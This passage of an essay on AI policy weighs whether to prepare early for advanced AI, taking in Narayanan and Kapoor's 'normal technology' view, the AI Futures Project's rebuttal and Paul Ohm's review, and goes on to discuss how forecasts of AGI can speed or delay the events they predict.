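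### Preparing early for an unknown world

Someone who expects AI to change society over fifty years may also use that as an excuse to leave the hard decisions to whoever is in office later.

Narayanan and Kapoor come close to recommending this for the more distant future. In a passage that the AI Futures Project quotes, they say that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have thought about an industrial world, but that trying to predict electricity or computers would have been futile. They describe a world with AI far more advanced than today's and do not think it necessary or useful to look further ahead. If that world arrives, they say, people will be better placed to prepare for what comes next.

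The AI Futures Project objects that people regularly wish their predecessors had started sooner on problems such as climate change, the American national debt, antibiotic resistance and the shortage of housing in large cities. It guesses that Narayanan and Kapoor have a gap of 50 to 100 years in mind, since electrification followed industrialisation by about that long. Even with a gap that long, it argues, the danger would fall on our children, and leaving them unprepared would be a betrayal.

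The examples do not quite answer the point, because a government that borrows too much or builds too few houses can roughly foresee the trouble it will cause, while nobody in 1780 could have drafted sensible rules for computers. This is the Collingridge dilemma again, in which control is easiest before anyone knows what needs controlling. The examples do show that people who postpone a problem tend to keep postponing it. They also suggest sorting preparations by how much they depend on a detailed picture of the future. Protecting employees who report dangers depends on one much less than a law about the rights of digital minds does.

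Despite its disagreements with Narayanan and Kapoor, the AI Futures Project says that many of their recommendations match its own, including incident reporting, transparency rules and protection for whistleblowers. The two sides disagree more about burdensome measures, such as restricting who may have a powerful model.

In a June 2026 review for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, law professor Paul Ohm explains that, on the normal-technology view, laws meant to prevent catastrophes from AGI would be premature because legislators would aim at the wrong targets. He stresses that this applies only to aggressive safety laws, such as the bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024. Legislators can still act on harms that people already face, such as deepfakes, lost jobs and damage to the environment. Ohm also thinks the phrase "normal technology" puts the burden of proof on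 those who say AI will be unlike anything before it.

Ohm's review makes Narayanan and Kapoor's case for waiting stronger than it is. They say people can prepare for what comes next once the world they describe has arrived, in which AI is far more advanced but people still control it. When Ohm quotes this passage, he replaces that condition, in square brackets, with AI models achieving superintelligence. People who waited until then might have no time to act, whereas they might have years if they prepared while AI was still controllable.

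A burden of proof also works best where doing nothing is safe. A court can acquit a defendant when the evidence is weak because the law treats wrongful conviction as worse than wrongful acquittal. With AI, both acting and waiting can do serious harm. It seems more sensible to ask for stronger evidence as a measure becomes more burdensome or harder to undo. A rule requiring companies to report accidents would then need little evidence, and a ban on publishing models would need a great deal.

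Jotwell's reviewer thinks Narayanan and Kapoor rely too much on resilience and say too little about how AI strengthens people who are already powerful. A small number of investors profit from taking risks with AI, and he wants the law to address that today, which it can do without waiting for anyone's forecast to come true.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast of a short race to advanced AI can help to create one, because it can affect what companies and governments do. Wang describes how this might happen through the idea of a *decisive strategic advantage*, a technological lead large enough to let its owner dominate the world. If officials think superintelligence will soon give such a lead, it makes sense for them to sprint towards it and block rivals. Wang thinks this helps explain why the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in 2022. Officials who expected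 a short race would hardly worry that the restrictions encouraged Chinese companies to invent alternatives, because they would expect the race to be over before the alternatives were ready.

This is Wang's interpretation, and officials may have had ordinary military reasons for the controls. Nobody has measured how much forecasts change the date AGI arrives. Suppose AGI would arrive in 2040 if nobody made any forecasts, and a famous forecast of 2028 moves the arrival a quarter of the way towards that date, to 2037. Critics could say the forecast was wrong by nine years, but society would still have lost three years of preparation.

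A forecast can also delay the event it predicts. If it frightens governments into regulating or companies into pausing, the event comes later than predicted, and the forecast looks wrong because people acted on it.

Forecasts about society may be easier to fulfil than forecasts about technology, because the people who hear a social forecast are often the ones who decide whether it comes true. When a well-known executive says the world won't meet its climate goals because it isn't organised to, some of the people who might have organised it will have less reason to try. The claim that laws can't change before AI arrives has the same effect on some of the people who might have changed them.

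Forecasts should still be published, because governments can't prepare for a danger that nobody has told them about. Climate scientists who say 1.5°C is out of reach are right to say so. But people who publish forecasts about AI owe their readers enough detail to use them properly, including what event they mean, how likely each date is and whether they stand to gain. Wang complains that *AI 2027* put a year in its title that was earlier than its authors' median forecast, and left important context to footnotes. The criticism is fair, because many people who see the title never read the footnotes. Kokotajlo and Lifland have since published regular revisions and compared their scenario with events. The AI Futures Project says it could not get Narayanan and Kapoor to commit to a timeline. This makes it harder to hold them to account, although they have agreed that strong AGI within a decade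 would count against their view.

People who act on a forecast have more responsibility, especially when others will be harmed if it is wrong. They could agree in advance what they will do if AI has not helped by a certain date, and cover some of the losses themselves. Electricity bills offer a small precedent. Schmidt reports that Microsoft has promised to pay rates that fully cover its data centres' energy costs, and that Anthropic will pay for all the grid upgrades its facilities need. A company that expects AI to cut its emissions after 2030 could make a similar promise about carbon by signing contracts now for clean power that it must buy if AI does not deliver those cuts.
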